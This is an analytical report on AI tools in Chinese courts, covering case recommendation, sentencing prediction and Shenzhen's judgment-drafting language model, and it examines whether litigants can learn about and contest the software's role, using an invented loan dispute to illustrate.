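# Contestability and Legitimacy of AI-Assisted Judging: Evidence from China's Smart Courts and Procedural Justice Research

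## What would it take to contest a judgment that AI helped to make?

In AI-assisted judging, software contributes to the findings, reasons or outcome of a case, and a human judge issues the decision. "System output" means whatever the software gives the judge, such as a similar case, a sentence range, a list of disputed issues or a draft of the reasons. The best-known example in the United States is COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered in *State v. Loomis* (2016). China has gone furthest in building such tools into ordinary court work. Its "smart courts" programme, under way since the mid-2010s, aims to digitise and partly automate the courts. One system in the southern city of Shenzhen covers case filing, document review, hearings and drafting, according to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025).

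Judges who use AI keep formal authority over the decision. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reported that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), which sets policy for China's lower courts, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role. Whether the judge's authority is an effective check on AI depends partly on the judge and partly on the losing party, who has the strongest motive to look for a mistake. Contestability is a party's practical ability to learn what contributed to a decision, dispute it and have it corrected.

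### A disputed loan

In an invented case, Zhao sues Lin for 500,000 yuan in a primary court, the lowest level of Chinese court. He has a bank record of the transfer and a chat message in which Lin wrote that he would have his money back next year. Lin admits that she received the money but says Zhao entrusted it to her to invest in a restaurant, run by a third person, that failed. The defendant in a similar real case, described in China Daily's *Dispute over private lending between Huang Rongji and Wang Shoulong* (2022), also admitted taking the money and called it an entrusted investment. The plaintiff had to prove that it was a loan.

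A court can use software at several points in Lin's case, though it doesn't have to use it at every one. At filing, a program checks that Zhao's papers are complete and classifies the claim as "private lending". That label follows Zhao's description of the money, even though nobody has decided anything yet.

Before the hearing, the software extracts facts from the documents and proposes a list of issues. If the listed issue is whether the parties agreed on a loan, Zhao has to prove that they did. If it is whether Lin has repaid the loan, the loan is already assumed and Lin has to prove repayment. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, single out the burden of proof because it settles cases where the evidence is insufficient, and because courts often apply it through complex and unwritten rules. Chinese law also gives the parties a role in framing the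 issues. Under Article 136 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), when a case needs a hearing, the litigants define the focus of the dispute through the exchange of evidence and similar steps.

The software then retrieves ten earlier judgments on private lending, and in nine of them the borrower lost. A search based on "entrusted investment" would have returned a different set. At the hearing, the software compares Lin's statements with the documents and suggests questions to the judge. Such prompts can help to establish the truth. China Daily reported that Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, credited the city's system with finding discrepancies in loan agreements, which led to further inquiry and helped to end a long-standing dispute in a single hearing. This is one judge's account of a single success, and she might have noticed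 the discrepancies unaided. In Lin's case, the suggested questions might focus on gaps in her story and miss those in Zhao's.

The judge decides for Zhao and has a language model write the reasons. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes this practice in a Chinese court, where the judge reaches an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to fit it, and the judge revises the text. If the judge had leaned towards Lin, the judge might have received a deviation warning, an automatic alert that a draft judgment differs from the pattern of similar cases.

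Lin receives a signed judgment. Article 155 of the Civil Procedure Law requires it to set out the claim, the facts, the applicable law, the reasons and the result, but does not require it to mention the list of issues, the ten cases or the suggested questions.

### How much the judge hands over

The software in Lin's case does several kinds of work, which put her at different degrees of risk. Checking that papers are complete, transcribing a hearing and filling in a template are clerical help, where errors are usually visible and easy to fix. A recommendation bears on how the judge sees or decides the case. The list of issues, the similar cases, the suggested questions and the deviation warning are all recommendations, even if they don't look like advice. Drafting supplies the words of the judgment. If the judge has truly decided beforehand, the draft provides reasons for a human choice,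 but a draft that arrives before the judge has settled on a result is itself a recommendation. The software makes a decision when its output takes effect without any human judgment on the case.

Recommendations are harder to distinguish from decisions in practice than in theory. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people to rate four procedures for making public decisions on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. In the first, an official decides alone. In the second, an algorithm decides and no human can override it. The other two combine an algorithm with an official who has discretion and the final say. In one of these, the official always analyses the case as well, while in the other the official usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case independently.

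Judges can therefore follow a rule that a human must decide while doing very different amounts of work. The judge could sign Lin's judgment after reading the chat messages afresh or after glancing at a draft. The difference is deference, which occurs when a judge moves towards the system's output because the system gave it. The signed judgment does not show whether the judge deferred.

### Four conditions

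Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". They wrote for United States government agencies that decide about individuals, on matters such as benefits, and their recommendations need some translation for a court. Applied to Lin, the definition yields four conditions:

1. She knows that the court used a system in her case, and for what.
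2. She can see what the system produced.
3. She can argue against that output before someone who has the power to change the result.
4. She can obtain correction if she is right.

To contest AI's role in a judgment, a person first has to know that AI was used. Landau and colleagues call notice "an essential prerequisite" and want individuals to learn when an automated process decided their case "in whole or part". They add that special care is necessary where the technology supports a human decision in the background, because the person affected may be unable to tell. Lin is in that position, since she met and spoke to a judge and received her judgment from one.

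Seeing the output matters because systems go wrong in different ways, and each kind of error calls for a different argument. Landau and colleagues note that the training data may be inaccurate or biased, the program may not reflect the law, the facts it holds about the person may be wrong or incomplete, and the human may misread an unclear recommendation. They also note that a probabilistic tool will produce some errors even when everyone uses it perfectly. If the software skipped a voice message in which Zhao asked about the restaurant's profits, Lin needs to see the extracted facts. If the problem is in the ten similar cases, she needs the list and probably the search terms. A general statement that the court uses AI would not help her with either problem. Landau and colleagues also ask that a system give the same output for the same inputs at the time of the challenge, which requires version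 control and careful records. Without them, Lin might see only what the program produces today, not what the judge saw.

The third condition excludes complaints that cannot change the outcome. A help desk at the software vendor could admit to Lin that the search was poor, and she would still owe 500,000 yuan. The fourth concerns the remedy, which may need to reach beyond the individual case because a successful challenge can expose a systemic fault. If an appeal court corrects the judgment against Lin but nobody repairs the search, the next defendant with an entrusted investment will get the same ten cases.

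A sceptic can reply that Lin needs none of this, because judges have always had help. The National People's Congress' *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018) assigns judge assistants to examine case materials and draft legal documents under the judge's guidance, and no general principle entitles a party to an assistant's notes. On this view, a judgment should be assessed by its stated reasons, which can be tested on appeal whoever wrote them. The argument is strong for drafting, where the software's contribution appears in the text. It is weaker for recommendations, because the reasons do not show a question that the judge never asked or an issue that dropped off the list. The comparison with assistants also weakens the sceptic's case. Under Articles 47 and 140 of the Civil Procedure Law, the court announces the judge assistants by name at the hearing, and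 a party may apply to have one removed for a conflict of interest. These articles give Lin some notice of the human help and a way to object to it, but they do not extend to software.

### Who can change the result

China has primary, intermediate and high people's courts, with the SPC above them. A case normally gets one appeal, and the judgment on appeal is final. Lin has 15 days from service of the judgment to appeal to the intermediate court, which examines the facts and law relevant to her requests. It can uphold the judgment, change it or, if the basic facts are unclear, send the case back. It may decide without a hearing if she brings no new facts, evidence or reasons and it considers a hearing unnecessary.

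The right to appeal depends partly on the size of the claim. The Civil Procedure Law provides a petty-claims procedure for simple money claims below half the local average annual wage, and the first judgment under it is final. The parties can also agree to use it for claims up to twice the average wage. Lin might therefore have no ordinary appeal in a dispute over 20,000 yuan.

After a final judgment, Lin could still apply for retrial, an exceptional reopening of the case. She would normally have six months to apply, and Zhao could enforce the judgment while she waited. Article 211 lists thirteen grounds for retrial, including new evidence sufficient to overturn the judgment, main evidence that the parties never cross-examined, wrong application of law, and unlawful denial of the right to debate. If the court rejects her application, she can turn to the procuratorate, the state prosecution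 service, which also supervises the courts and can press for a retrial.

Every court also has an adjudication committee, made up of its president, vice-presidents and senior judges, which can affect the result before judgment by deciding how the law applies in major, difficult or complicated cases. Under Article 39 of the Organic Law, a panel that refers a case to the committee must carry out the committee's decision, and the judgment must normally disclose that decision and the reasons for it. The articles on committee meetings allow the chief procurator to attend without a vote but make no provision for the parties.

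Trial supervision, the oversight of a judge's pending cases by senior judges in the same court, can extend to more ordinary cases. (The Civil Procedure Law uses the same phrase as its heading for retrial, which is a different procedure.) *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) traces the present form of trial supervision to SPC documents of 2015 and 2021. Court leaders may ask a judge to report on a case, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider, or refer the matter to a meeting of judges or to the committee. They have these powers mainly over four types of case: group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a significant social impact, cases that may conflict with earlier decisions of the same or a higher court, and cases in which someone has reported misconduct by the judge. An ordinary loan dispute could fall under the third type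 if a search for similar cases found a conflicting decision.

The judge who decides a case, however, is answerable for the decision. The Organic Law makes a judge sitting alone accountable for both the facts and the law. The judicial responsibility reform of the mid-2010s gave this rule force by ending the practice of court leaders signing off on judgments in cases they had not heard, and by making judges accountable for life for the quality of their cases, as Papagianneas recounts. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Shall Undergo Review and Approval Before Rendering Judgments* sets out one objection to the old practice, which was that a court president could substantially affect a judgment and bear no responsibility for it. Software brings back part of that arrangement because it can shape a judgment without having heard the parties, while the judge still bears all the responsibility.

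### Two senses of legitimacy

Lin might lose and still think the court treated her fairly. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a court has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is whether the court's authority is justified, whatever people believe. A court can have either kind without the other. If the judge was courteous and Lin never learned of the ten cases, she may be confident in the court because she lacks the information that would test that confidence. People may also distrust a careful court without good reason.

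Most research on the first sense comes from the psychology of procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker founded the field in the 1970s. They argued that disputants judge the procedure as well as the verdict, and find it fair when they have "process control", the chance to voice their concerns to try to influence the result. Later writers usually call this "voice". *Procedure*, a paper by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues from the same research programme, concludes that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants perceive them.

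Gerald Leventhal, who studied how organisations allocate resources, expanded the list in 1980. His rules, as *Organizational Justice* summarises them, include consistency, the suppression of bias, accuracy, ethicality and correctability, which means there is a way to fix a bad decision. Correctability is close to the last of the four conditions. Software might plausibly make a court's decisions more consistent but harder to correct.

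Thibaut and Walker saw voice mainly as a way to influence the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also read their treatment as a sign of their standing in the group. Neutrality suggests that the authority has no favourites, and respect suggests that it takes the person seriously. A judge shows trustworthy motives by evidently trying to do right by the parties, which gives them a reason to accept a decision they cannot check. According to the theory, people who see these qualities in a court regard it as legitimate and therefore tend to obey it, even when they lose and nobody is watching. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that accuracy explains part of this link, because people expect fair procedures to produce more accurate results. They also suggest that software could both improve and worsen perceptions of fairness, because a program may appear free of personal bias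 and yet treat a person as a data point.

The theory predicts when Lin will accept her judgment and pay, but it cannot establish that she ought to. Her chance to be heard, which the theory calls voice, shows why. Lin spoke at length about the restaurant, and the judge listened. But if the list of issues already assumed that there was a loan, the question she was addressing had been closed before she spoke.

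## What have China's courts automated, and what do their rules forbid?

A program could find ten earlier judgments for Lin's case only because Chinese courts had put their decisions into databases. That work began in 2013, when the SPC issued a five-year plan for court information technology and opened China Judgments Online, a public website for court decisions. The site held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022. Papagianneas explains that programs use such databases to recommend cases to judges or monitor judges' decisions.

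Digitising the files of pending cases took longer. In 2016 the SPC told courts to create digital versions of documents while a case was in progress. Its 2017 Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction turned local experiments into a task for every court. It defines a smart court as one that handles all business online, discloses the whole process as the law requires and offers "all-round intelligent services". The SPC also wanted the digital process to allow "full traceability, dynamic oversight, and early warning", so from an early stage the programme was a way to monitor judges as well as help them.

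Local courts still chose much of their own software, usually in partnership with a technology company. Jilin province's high court put existing procedures online, while Zhejiang's worked with Alibaba on a fully online process for disputes over sales on Alibaba's shopping sites. Papagianneas traces the differences between cities to this practice of setting goals centrally and testing the details locally. Findings about a system in Shanghai or Shenzhen therefore may not hold for courts elsewhere.

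### Similar judgments for similar cases

Courts were trying out sentencing software before the smart courts existed. A district court in Shandong province developed a program with technology companies in 2006 (Guo and Yang, 2025, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*). In the following decade, consistency between judgments became national policy under the slogan "similar judgments for similar cases". Du (2019) explains in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* that a judge should apply the same criteria used in earlier decisions by the same court or a higher court, or in other cases with guiding significance.

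The SPC promoted this goal as a means of supervising trials during the judicial reforms of 2014 to 2017, partly because the same reforms ended sign-off by court leaders. The courts then needed another way to notice unusual decisions. They could compare decisions with earlier cases, and software made this practical on a large scale.

Greater consistency also seemed likely to improve the courts' standing. Papagianneas describes a serious crisis of legitimacy in the Chinese judiciary, and an official culture that regards computers as accurate, objective and "scientific". Officials still expressed this hope at a national court conference in November 2026. According to Guangming Online's *最高法：要深刻认识“智辅”应用的主体是“人”，司法责任也须由法官承担* (2026), they said that AI assistance helps to unify the application of law, make outcomes predictable and lead parties to accept judgments and stop litigating. However, the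 fact that Lin's judgment matches ten earlier ones gives her a reason to accept it only if those cases resemble hers.

Courts can find such cases with Faxin, a national legal database that the SPC launched in 2016 and later connected to their case-handling software. Its second version uses the pending case's digital file to build a "portrait" of the case, made up of the legal relationship between the parties, the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis of the claim. It then looks for matches and sorts them by authority. The SPC's guiding cases come first, followed by "typical cases" and the high courts' reference cases, and ordinary judgments rank by the level of the court. Faxin also retrieves legal provisions that appear relevant and, when a judge cites one in a draft, shows its revision history and purpose.

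Papagianneas gives no formula for how Faxin weighs the features of a case. The judge and court staff see the results and can make small corrections to the labels, but Papagianneas describes no stage at which the parties check them. If the portrait wrongly shows Lin's case as private lending, she depends on the judge to notice. Her lawyer could run a search, since Faxin also serves lawyers and the public, but it might not return the list the judge saw.

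### Inside Shanghai's 206 system

The most ambitious local project is "206", a system for criminal cases that the Shanghai High Court began building in 2017 with the voice-recognition company iFlytek. Police officers, prosecutors and court staff helped develop it, and all three institutions use it. Papagianneas lists 26 functions, drawn from Cui's 2020 account of the project. These are the functions the designers intended, and daily practice may differ.

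Early in a case, the system helps officials check the evidence in the case file, which includes scanned papers and recordings. Text recognition makes the scans searchable, speech recognition transcribes the audio, and language-processing software extracts information from both. The system then helps officials compare the file with stored standards for criminal evidence and verify that the investigators followed procedure. At trial, it can find and display a piece of evidence as the court discusses it.

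These checks could help defendants. Chinese courts are weaker than the police, and judges find it hard to reject evidence that the police submit. An automatic alert about a gap in the file gives a judge some support for doing so. The alerts also create more work for the police and prosecutors, who pushed back against the system, according to research that Papagianneas cites.

Some courts and procuratorates have also tried to score the risk of releasing a suspect before trial. Under Article 81 of the Criminal Procedure Law, the authorities should arrest a suspect when there is evidence of a crime, a prison sentence is possible, and bail would not prevent certain dangers, such as flight, a new offence or interference with witnesses. Guo and Yang call this last condition, "social danger", the most subjective of the three. The Shanghai High Court's scoring system has 32 indicators, and one in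 the city of Yuncheng has 60. An official enters information about the suspect, the model assigns a score and a risk level, and the official then decides. More indicators don't guarantee more accuracy. Nobody can observe whether a suspect in custody would have fled on bail, so the model's false alarms are hard to detect.

The central function of 206 is to recommend similar cases and sentences. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin) reports that the system uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the accused. Developers trained its deep-learning model on past verdicts, from which it learned how such variables relate to outcomes. The recommended sentence therefore estimates what courts have usually done. If courts treated unemployed defendants too harshly in the past, the model may do the same.

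Prosecutors and judges see the predicted sentence, and a defendant may see it during plea negotiations. Prosecutors recommend a sentence to the judge, and 87% of criminal cases are now "plea leniency" cases, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might show a defendant a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if they plead guilty. The prediction can then affect the outcome before the judge has considered the sentence.

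In data from Shanghai's procuratorate, Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with the system's support and 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin see this as a sign of real improvement, but the gap of about ten percentage points has several possible explanations. A model trained on past verdicts may just be good at predicting what judges will do. Prosecutors may have used the system more in routine cases, where judges agree with them anyway. Or the judges may have seen similar output from the 206 system and deferred to it, in which case their agreement is not an independent check on the recommendation.

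Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives some reason to worry about deference. Once prosecutors had seen a recommended sentence, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might justify a different one. Wu and Lin call this an anchoring effect. They also warn that the system's complexity makes it easy to avoid responsibility, since a prosecutor, a judge and a developer can each blame another for a mistake.

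Their most troubling finding is that defence lawyers have no access to 206, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that the prosecution is using it. The companies that supply the technology invoke trade secrets. If the prosecutor shows a defendant a prediction, the defendant knows that it exists but cannot test it. Notice therefore depends on the prosecutor's choice, and the other elements of contestability described in the previous section are missing.

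### Language models run by courts

Unlike these earlier tools, large language models write text, predicting likely continuations from patterns in their training data, so they can supply a paragraph of reasons as easily as a list of cases. The best-known court system that uses one, in Shenzhen, went into service on 28 June 2024, and courts there had used it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice records that the high court's drafting system in the island province of Hainan has reportedly halved the time needed to produce a judgment and cut drafting time for procedural documents by 90%. These figures measure volume and speed, but do not show whether the judgments were right or how closely the judges read the drafts.

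The SPC has also developed its own model. The Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), an account on its website, lists the training material as laws, judicial interpretations, policy documents and a large number of cases from courts across the country. The model runs inside "One Net", the courts' unified case-handling system, and participants in the SPC's consultations said that it incorporates the court's case library and legal question-and-answer service. One participant argued that running the model internally protects it from contaminated information. Running it internally also means that a party cannot simply open the tool and repeat the judge's query. In November 2026 the model was still being piloted in some intermediate and basic courts, while the Shenzhen system was already part of ordinary work in that city.

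### What the 2022 opinion forbids

The main national rules on these tools are in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a judicial policy document from the Supreme People's Court (SPC) that took effect on 8 December 2022. Papagianneas ranks such opinions below the SPC's national Rules, which all courts must adopt and which override local procedures. He also finds that this one gives little detail.

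Article 5 contains the central limits:

- AI may not decide a case in place of the judge, however far the technology advances.
- Its output may serve only as a reference, either for adjudication or for the supervision and management of trials.
- Judicial personnel must always make the decision, and whoever decides bears the responsibility.
- Users may choose whether to use AI assistance and may stop using it. The Chinese version, in the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), adds that they may stop at any time.

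The ban on replacing the judge would rule out a judgment that took effect without human involvement, but not one that a judge signed after glancing at the draft. The article also does not define how much weight a judge may give a "reference", so judges could use that term for the output whether they always adopted it or always rejected it.

The mention of supervision allows court leaders to consult the output when they oversee a judge's work, so an output that the judge found unconvincing may still matter to a superior. Under Article 10, courts should also support deviation warnings. A judge's right to decline assistance when drafting does not obviously include a right to avoid the comparison behind such a warning.

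Responsibility gives judges a reason to check what they sign, but it works less well when they cannot find out why the system produced a result. Article 6 addresses this problem in principle by requiring that data collection, the analysis of legal language and the logic behind suggested decisions be open to review in a form that people can explain, test and verify. But it assigns this review to the "relevant" responsible bodies and does not name the parties to a case among them. Courts must also explain a product's functions and limits in understandable terms when they put it into use.

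Several other articles set standards without specifying how to enforce them. Article 4 requires AI products to be free from discrimination and prohibits letting biased data or models affect the fairness of a trial. Article 13 makes the SPC responsible for guiding and regulating the systems that lower courts build. Article 20 calls for ethical reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments, through bodies such as an ethics committee for judicial AI. The opinion promotes AI tools at least as much as it restrains them. Article 8 directs courts to support similar-case recommendation, help with judgments in every type of dispute, and the drafting and review of documents.

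The SPC's 2021 Online Litigation Rules require the parties' consent for a court to conduct a case online. The court must explain the procedure and its consequences to them, and they can ask to return to an offline procedure midway, as Papagianneas recounts. The 2022 opinion has no comparable provision for AI assistance. Article 5 gives the choice to "users" without defining them. Lin does not operate the judge's software, so the opinion gives her no clear way to refuse an AI-drafted judgment.

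### The 2026 work report and the draft opinion

Zhang Jun's March 2026 speech insisting on an "assistive" role for AI was the SPC's annual work report. Caixin reported that he also called for steady and prudent development of AI-assisted trial systems and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Zhu (2026) explains in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that a work report carries political weight because many stakeholders, including senior Party leaders, review it beforehand. It summarises the past year's achievements and sets goals for the next, but it does not give litigants a rule to invoke.

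China's courts want help with a large and growing caseload. The draft text of the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026) reports 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases before the country's courts in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before.

The SPC is drafting more detailed rules. In November 2026 it held two meetings with legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from other central bodies to discuss a draft Opinion on Regulating AI-Assisted Trial Work. The court says the draft is meant to fill gaps in the existing rules so that further pilots proceed in an orderly way. Neither the court's account nor Legal Daily's *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作*, which covered the meetings on 23 November, includes the draft text. No adopted version is known as of early December 2026. Another SPC opinion on AI, published in September and described in the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), tells judges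 how to decide disputes about AI, such as those over face-swapping or self-driving cars, but does not govern their own use of it.

According to the SPC, the participants agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that courts must put the quality of judgments first and never pursue efficiency alone. They also agreed that the systems must run inside the courts' own network on reliable data, that judges must answer for their decisions, and that court leaders must supervise them. Courts should test the tools thoroughly and not rush ahead for publicity. None of this binds a court yet. It is the SPC's summary of meetings that its president chaired, and the final text may differ.

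In the published comments on the draft, one official proposed ethical tests before a system goes into operation, monitoring throughout its use and an evaluation afterwards. Others wanted a separate chapter for prohibitions and a clear distinction between generative AI and older data-analysis tools. One speaker asked the SPC to consult more front-line judges. Two lawyers took part in the meetings, but none of the remarks the court published concerns telling parties about a system's role or letting them object to its output.

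### Did judges have to consult AI in every case?

The evidence reported in 2022 does not show that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case, though press coverage gave rise to that claim. If true, it would make the right to decline meaningless. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that, according to the SPC, AI "has a role in every verdict". The report was based on a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, the director of the SPC's information centre, and his colleagues, who also credited the technology with cutting judges' average workload by more than a third. Xu wrote that the system connected to the desk of every working judge, but a judge who is connected to it may not use it, and a "role" in a verdict could be as small as checking the text for errors.

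The best support for the claim is the duty to search for similar cases. Du describes an SPC opinion, issued for trial implementation, that requires judges to search for similar and related cases before they give judgment. He also wrote in 2019 that the SPC was still considering the mechanism, so its status at the time is unclear. The duty does not require judges to obtain a machine's recommendation on the outcome, let alone follow it.

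Since December 2022, Article 5 has contradicted any general duty to consult AI. Use also appears to have been patchy before then. Papagianneas notes that, in its development plan for 2019 to 2023, the SPC criticised courts for building systems and hardly using them, and acknowledged large differences between regions. Later research on 206 also suggests that use was uneven. Wu and Lin could compare recommendations made with and without the system only because prosecutors sometimes worked without it, and the abstract of their 2025 article, *Access to technology, access to justice*, lists utilisation among the system's critical challenges. The 206 evidence covers only Shanghai and mostly prosecutors, but universal use should have been easiest to find there.

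The claim is partly true. Faxin can show judges similar cases they didn't request, so a judge with no duty to consult AI may still see its output.

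## How do Shenzhen judges use a language model to write judgments?

Shenzhen's courts have used a language model since June 2024 that is arguably the first in the world to systematically help judges write opinions, according to Liu and Li. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, has followed the project since its early stages and described it at length to Yicai in June 2026. He supports wider use of such systems, which he considers low-risk and highly beneficial, so his doubts carry some weight.

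### How the court built the system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. Its judges had too many cases, ChatGPT had recently appeared, and the SPC's 2022 opinion encouraged courts to adopt AI. The court supplied money and eleven judges, who worked on the project full time. Liu compares them to product managers at a technology company, because they had to make sure the model did what judges need in their daily work. Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), which summarises a white paper the court published that September, reports that 40 judges in all took part in development at various times and more than 300 in testing. The team divided the court's work into five stages and 85 procedures, and looked in each for repetitive checking and sorting that software could do.

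The developers took one of the leading Chinese language models of the time and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on all current laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations; judgments from China Judgments Online and the courts' own case library; legal books and articles; and data from the courts' question-and-answer service. At launch, the training data was about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was about as large as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The developers have since upgraded the system several times and changed its underlying models, so findings about the 2024 version may not hold for the current one.

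A language model can cite a legal provision that does not exist. The Shenzhen system reduces this risk through retrieval, in which a program searches an authoritative legal database and gives the model the text it finds to use in the draft. Liu thinks that made-up content is now very rare. He says the program has less to search for because the reasons in a Chinese judgment rest on statutes and cannot cite earlier cases. Many judges who used the system also told him that it retrieved statutes reliably, but this is their impression rather than a measured error rate. Retrieval cannot prevent every legal mistake, since a draft can accurately quote a real article on loans when the case is actually about an investment.

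Liu describes three main functions of the system. It summarises the facts from the claim, the defence and the evidence, and identifies the disputed issues. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. Its core function is to help write the reasons for the judgment. The court first used the system only in civil and commercial cases, but later extended it to administrative and criminal ones.

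In 2026 the court added an agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. When a judge asks a question, the agent works out how to find the answer in the case file. Southern Metropolis Daily distinguishes this analytical help, which includes legal calculations for particular types of claim, from agents that handle procedural chores. The procedural agents track deadlines and, once the judge confirms, prepare procedural documents and archive closed cases.

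### Decision, draft, revision

Liu and Li found that judges typically decide first, have the model draft the reasons and then revise the draft. In the dispute between Zhao and Lin, the judge would read the file, hear both sides and conclude that the 500,000 yuan was a loan that Lin must repay, all before the model drafts the reasons. According to the court's white paper, the judge must supply the findings of fact, the application of the law and the result before the system drafts anything. The white paper also bars the system from offering a conclusion at the press of a button.

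The model then drafts reasoning to support the given result. It might connect the bank record and Lin's chat message to the legal definition of a loan, and explain why her account of the restaurant investment fails. The judge checks the draft against the file, corrects it, adds whatever is missing and signs it. China Daily reported that the time needed to prepare a document at this stage fell from an hour to under five minutes.

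This order of work keeps the draft from suggesting the result, but it does not keep the software out of the provisional decision. The judge in Lin's case may already have read the model's summary of the facts, adopted its list of issues and asked its questions. If the summary left out the voice message about the restaurant's profits, the judge could decide against Lin in good faith before the model wrote a word of the reasons. This kind of help is common. By 31 August 2026, the system had assisted with reading 609,000 case files, with 269,000 hearings and with drafting 678,000 documents, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. (The last figure may include procedural documents, so it is not a count of judgments with machine-written reasons.)

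The agent makes the order of work harder to maintain, because a judge who asks it whether the evidence shows an agreement to lend gets an analysis of the very question the judge has to settle first. The court has set limits on such use in guidelines issued with Tsinghua University's Institute for Internet Justice and the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data. The Shenzhen institute's page *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* explains that courts may not delegate adjudication or approval to an agent. The guidelines also list the improper transfer of core decision-making power among the technology's risks. But a judge who asks for an analysis and agrees with it has not formally delegated anything, so the prohibition would be hard to apply to that exchange.

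### What about twenty interviews can establish

Liu interviewed about twenty local judges and technical developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them since. Such interviews are good evidence of how people fit a tool into their work and why some dislike it. Liu's interviews also show that the order of decision, draft and revision set out in the court's rules exists in practice.

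We cannot tell from Liu's interviews how often judges decide a case before they consult the model's draft. Shenzhen had 1,173 judges at the time, according to China Daily, and Liu interviewed only twenty or so people, some of them developers. The interviews took place in the system's first five months, when its model was much weaker. Judges also have a reason to say that they decide first, because the SPC's rules require the decision to be theirs. A judge may sincerely believe this but have been leaning only slightly one way before reading a persuasive draft. To find out, a researcher would need to compare what judges thought before they saw the draft with the judgments they signed.

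According to the interviews, many judges resisted the tool at first because learning a new way of working took effort, but most changed their minds after trying it and began to use it often. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that the AI retained details that even careful notes could miss.

Judges who specialise in small-loan cases remained uninterested. Those cases rarely need complicated reasoning, so a tool for writing reasons saves them little work. Some other judges found it of limited use in extremely complex cases, and one found it unhelpful in both very simple and very complex ones. Judges with long experience of company law disagreed, saying they had used it to write reasons in many complex disputes. A deputy court president worried that judges who are good with AI would pull ahead of the others. If courts compare judges by the number of cases they close,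 this gap could pressure reluctant judges to use a tool they are formally free to decline.

### Can a good draft entrench a bad decision?

Liu and Li suggest that this way of working may amplify a judge's errors and biases. Suppose the judge takes a dislike to Lin and provisionally decides against her. The judge gives the model that result, and the model selects facts and writes a well-organised argument for it. Reading the argument makes the judge more confident, although the model has not given a second opinion. The judge has also missed the chance to notice a gap in the reasoning while writing it. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" and thinks better models could make it worse because their arguments would be more convincing.

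The idea draws on behavioural science research, and an earlier experiment by Liu gives it some support. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, he gave serving Chinese judges a case with a detail likely to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by the detail than those who went straight to the decision, apparently because writing made them think about the case rather than the defendant.

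However, those judges wrote their reasons before they decided, whereas judges in Shenzhen decide first. If judges without AI also decide first and then write reasons to justify the result, the writing may never have been much of a safeguard, and using the model removes little protection. The danger depends on how often judges used to change their minds while writing a judgment, which is hard to observe from outside.

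Liu raised another concern in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), saying that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". The same model could presumably have written an equally fluent judgment for Lin, so a judge can learn very little from a smooth draft about whether the decision is right. When a judge writing unaided struggles to explain a result, that can be a sign that something is wrong with it. A capable model may make the result easy to explain even though the problem is still there.

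Liu and Li tested their hypothesis that a model's drafts entrench errors in an experiment with real judges, and they describe the evidence as "mixed". The experiment therefore neither confirms the hypothesis nor rules it out. In 2025, HKU Bulletin wrote that a line of study "has found" that language models may reinforce judicial bias, which sounds firmer than this result allows. Liu told Yicai in June 2026 that the hypothesis still lacked sufficient evidence and was mainly a concern he had as a researcher. A more decisive test would take judges who hold the same provisional view of the same flawed case, have some write their own reasons and others revise a model's draft, and count how many in each group changed the result.

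### From 495 cases per judge to 744

The court's count of cases assisted by the system rose from 600,000 in June 2026 to more than 700,000 by the end of August. The court says the system "deeply empowered" these cases, which could mean anything from summarizing the file to drafting the reasons in full.

Each judge closed an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to the court's own social media post, which Zheng reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That implies a 2024 average of 495, compared with a national average of 354 that year, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026).

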